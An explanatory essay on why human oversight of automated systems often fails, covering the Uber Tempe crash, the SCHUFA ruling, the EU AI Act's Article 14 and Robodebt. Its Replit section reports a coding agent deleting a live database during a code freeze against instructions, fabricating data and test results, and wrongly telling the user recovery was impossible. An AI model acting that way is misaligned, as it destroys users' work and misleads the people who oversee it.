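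Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops, and relied on the operator instead. But the system "is not designed to alert the operator," according to the preliminary report, as quoted by Connecticut Public (2018). The operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's screen, but police had determined that she was watching a television show.

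The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works without help. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

The operator failed at the level of a single action by not braking. But managers had already decided, at the level of method, to make the car's safety depend on one person noticing a rare event during hours of uneventful driving. They had weighed false alarms against missed dangers and relied on her to catch the dangers the car missed.

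An alarm might not have saved Herzberg. The software detected the emergency little more than a second before impact, which is roughly the time an alert driver needs to start braking. An operator who was watching the road would have had longer, and the NTSB concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That conclusion does not show that a company can keep its operators attentive for a whole shift.

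### An instruction that blocked nothing

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The AI Incident Database's entry *Replit* records that the agent reportedly deleted his live database during the freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. It also reportedly fabricated data and test results.

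Lemkin had instructed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). This appeared to give him control over individual actions, but it depended on the agent following the instruction. An enforced approval prompt would have blocked the deletion until he approved it. Lemkin never received a request to approve the deletion, so he did not overlook one.

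The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's description of its rollback function, which covers database changes. Lemkin's posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* show that he tried the function and it worked, while Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the recovery as manual. The data was recoverable either way, but a user who trusted the agent's account might have given up. After an accident, people need information about the damage that does not depend on the agent that caused it.

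Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these changes relies on the user paying closer attention. The first removes the agent's access to production data, the second makes mistakes easier to undo, and the third lets the user influence the work before it starts.

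The evidence for this case is thinner than for the other two. The public record consists mainly of posts by the customer and the chief executive, and includes no independent inquiry. The agent generated the explanation that it had "panicked", but a language model can generate such a sentence whatever led to the deletion. No one published how many other users had given similar instructions without losing anything.

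### When a score is already the decision

European law has tried to address decisions in which human involvement is only nominal. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the refusal of an online credit application.

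Under Article 22, an organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The organisation must then protect the person's rights, at least by letting them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU reads the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

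The word "solely" seems to let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee sign each refusal. The case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, concerned a similar division of labour between two companies. A woman whom the court called OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

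The CJEU considered three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and it had to affect the person significantly. The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases".

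The judges also considered that if the score were only preparation, applicants could be left without an explanation. The agency would not have to give one, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The data protection lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that under the ruling the duties fall on the agency and not just the lender.

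The test is how much the output influences the decision, not how advanced the technology is. A points score with ten items can be an automated decision, while a far more complex model may not be if officers use its output as one consideration among several. A decision may still count as automated if a loan officer has the authority to approve a low-scoring applicant but almost never does so.

It remains unclear how much influence is too much. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the result rests on the German court's factual finding about refusals. But a high refusal rate does not prove that officers defer to the score, since applicants with low scores may actually be poor risks. A bank that wants to show that its officers make the decisions could have some of them assess a sample of files without the score, then compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it.

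The answer may also differ between applicants at the same bank. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a very low score and has its officers review those with middling scores, of whom they approve half. By the court's reasoning, the score would determine the outcome for the first group but probably not for the second. Telling all applicants that "a human makes the final decision" would mislead those with very low scores.

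Even after the ruling, an applicant who wants to contest the result may need a person at both the agency and the bank. The agency can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but can't grant the loan, and the bank that can grant it may be unable to say what lowered the score.

### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 22 protects the person affected by a decision, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the companies that build and use AI. Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness. It requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build some safeguards into the product and can leave others for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to set up. All of these safeguards must suit the risk, the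 context and the system's autonomy.

Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe halt.

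A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for credit assessment and other stand-alone uses on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. It moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product, and adds that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the detailed standards. Companies must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

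| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person, whatever the technology | High-risk AI systems, including many that only advise |
| Human role | Reconsidering the decision | Monitoring, overriding and stopping the system |
| When the person takes part | Usually afterwards, if the affected person asks | While the system is in use |
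| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products |

The second item on the list, awareness of automation bias, is the weakest safeguard. It does little by itself, and doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when a language model gave them wrong advice. The power to stop a system can also be of little use in practice. The operator in Tempe had a brake pedal, which is about as good as a stop control can be, but the crash still happened.

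Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, but it does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch. A bank could give its officers a clear screen, a training course and an override button, and they could still approve everything.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how companies should comply with the duty or how anyone will enforce it. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, since national authorities received enforcement powers in August 2026, though some countries may still have to set those authorities up. Her examples of who ends up doing the work are more telling. She describes companies that dismissed experienced staff and rehired them as contractors to supervise the software. She also cites a report that contractors grading OpenAI's answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading, which shows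 that a company can fill the overseer's position and still get no human judgment.

Even if Article 14 had applied everywhere at the time, it would probably not have covered any of the three failures directly. The Act lists systems for reclaiming welfare benefits as high-risk, but its definition of AI excludes rules written entirely by people that a computer only executes, such as Robodebt's averaging. Separate vehicle legislation governs cars, and a general coding agent is not on the list of high-risk uses. Article 22 would have fitted Robodebt better because it applies regardless of how sophisticated the processing is.

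### Green's case against oversight rules

Rules of this kind are based on the assumption that overseers can do what the law requires of them. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, rejects that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

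Green first cites experiments to argue that people are generally bad at overseeing algorithms, because they follow wrong advice and override good advice. His more original argument is that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, since it makes a faulty tool seem acceptable. An agency whose risk score is inaccurate or biased can answer critics by saying that an official always makes the final decision. The debate then turns to how the official should use the score rather than whether the agency should have bought it.

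The rule also changes who takes the blame. If a decision turns out badly, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved it, although she did not choose the tool, set its cut-off or decide her daily caseload. Something similar happened after the Tempe crash. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job, but other people had designed it and removed the second operator.

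Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for that decision at all. If it proposed human oversight, it would also need evidence that people can oversee the tool in the way it proposes. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval.

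The first step of Green's argument is too general. Screeners at the Pennsylvania child abuse hotline did resist wrong scores, because the phone calls gave them information the tool lacked. His proposal allows for this, since the county could offer that finding as its evidence. A bank whose officers see only the model's inputs would find it harder to produce such evidence.

Robodebt is a more serious test of the alternative, institutional oversight. The scheme passed two reviews, one by the Cabinet and one by the Ombudsman, because officials withheld or misrepresented what they knew. Another committee with the same papers would probably have approved it too. Public review might have worked better. The Royal Commission observed that a law to permit income averaging would certainly have met opposition in parliament and among the public, so publishing the rule could have stopped the scheme or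 forced a change.

Approval in advance has limits. A vendor may update the model a month later, or the applicants may change, and the evidence on human oversight then no longer describes the system in use. Green also writes about governments, and a private lender can't put its credit model to a public vote, although a financial regulator could demand the same evidence.

### Someone to answer and someone to appeal to

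A person may be owed human involvement in a decision even if it does not make the decision more accurate. One reason is accountability, meaning that an identifiable person has to explain the decision and bear consequences if it was wrong. Software can produce an explanation, but it can't be dismissed from a job or questioned under oath. Another reason is contestability, meaning that the people affected can object and get the outcome changed.

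Neither reason requires a person to approve every case. Accountability works best when it falls on whoever controlled the choice that went wrong. At a lender, the manager who set the cut-off should answer for it, and a loan officer should answer for the files she had the time and information to judge. Holding her responsible for the cut-off as well would misplace blame in the way Green describes.

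Even a public inquiry may be slow to hold people accountable. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings against two Robodebt officials in 2026, eleven years after the scheme began. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

Contestability has a practical advantage over routine review. An officer who checks a file before a refusal usually sees the same data the computer used. When an applicant objects, the officer also gets whatever the applicant brings, such as payslips, a corrected bank record or proof that a debt belongs to someone with the same name. Such separate information makes an override worth having, and the applicant has a strong reason to supply it.

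However, people can object to a decision only if they know what it was based on. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that Robodebt's letters did not state the basis for the debts, so recipients could not tell whether the debts were wrong. Those who did understand the problem often lacked proof, because the scheme asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, while the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

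Appeals can also help keep a bad rule in place. In 2014, officials in the department that designed Robodebt agreed that internal reviews and appeals would deal with inaccurate debts. Policy advisers in the other department warned that the government could not let a debt based on averaged income reach a tribunal, and would have to investigate fully whenever someone asked for a review. Under such an arrangement, people who don't object keep paying, even if everyone who does object may get a correct answer.

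The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and technical quality. It further recommended that the departments identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and that the body replacing the tribunal publish its significant social security rulings. The people who can change a rule would then learn what reviewers found in individual cases.

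A lender could do this at little cost by recording why appeals succeed. If a third of the successful ones came from applicants with seasonal incomes, its managers would know to check how the tool handles such incomes, including for refused applicants who never appealed.
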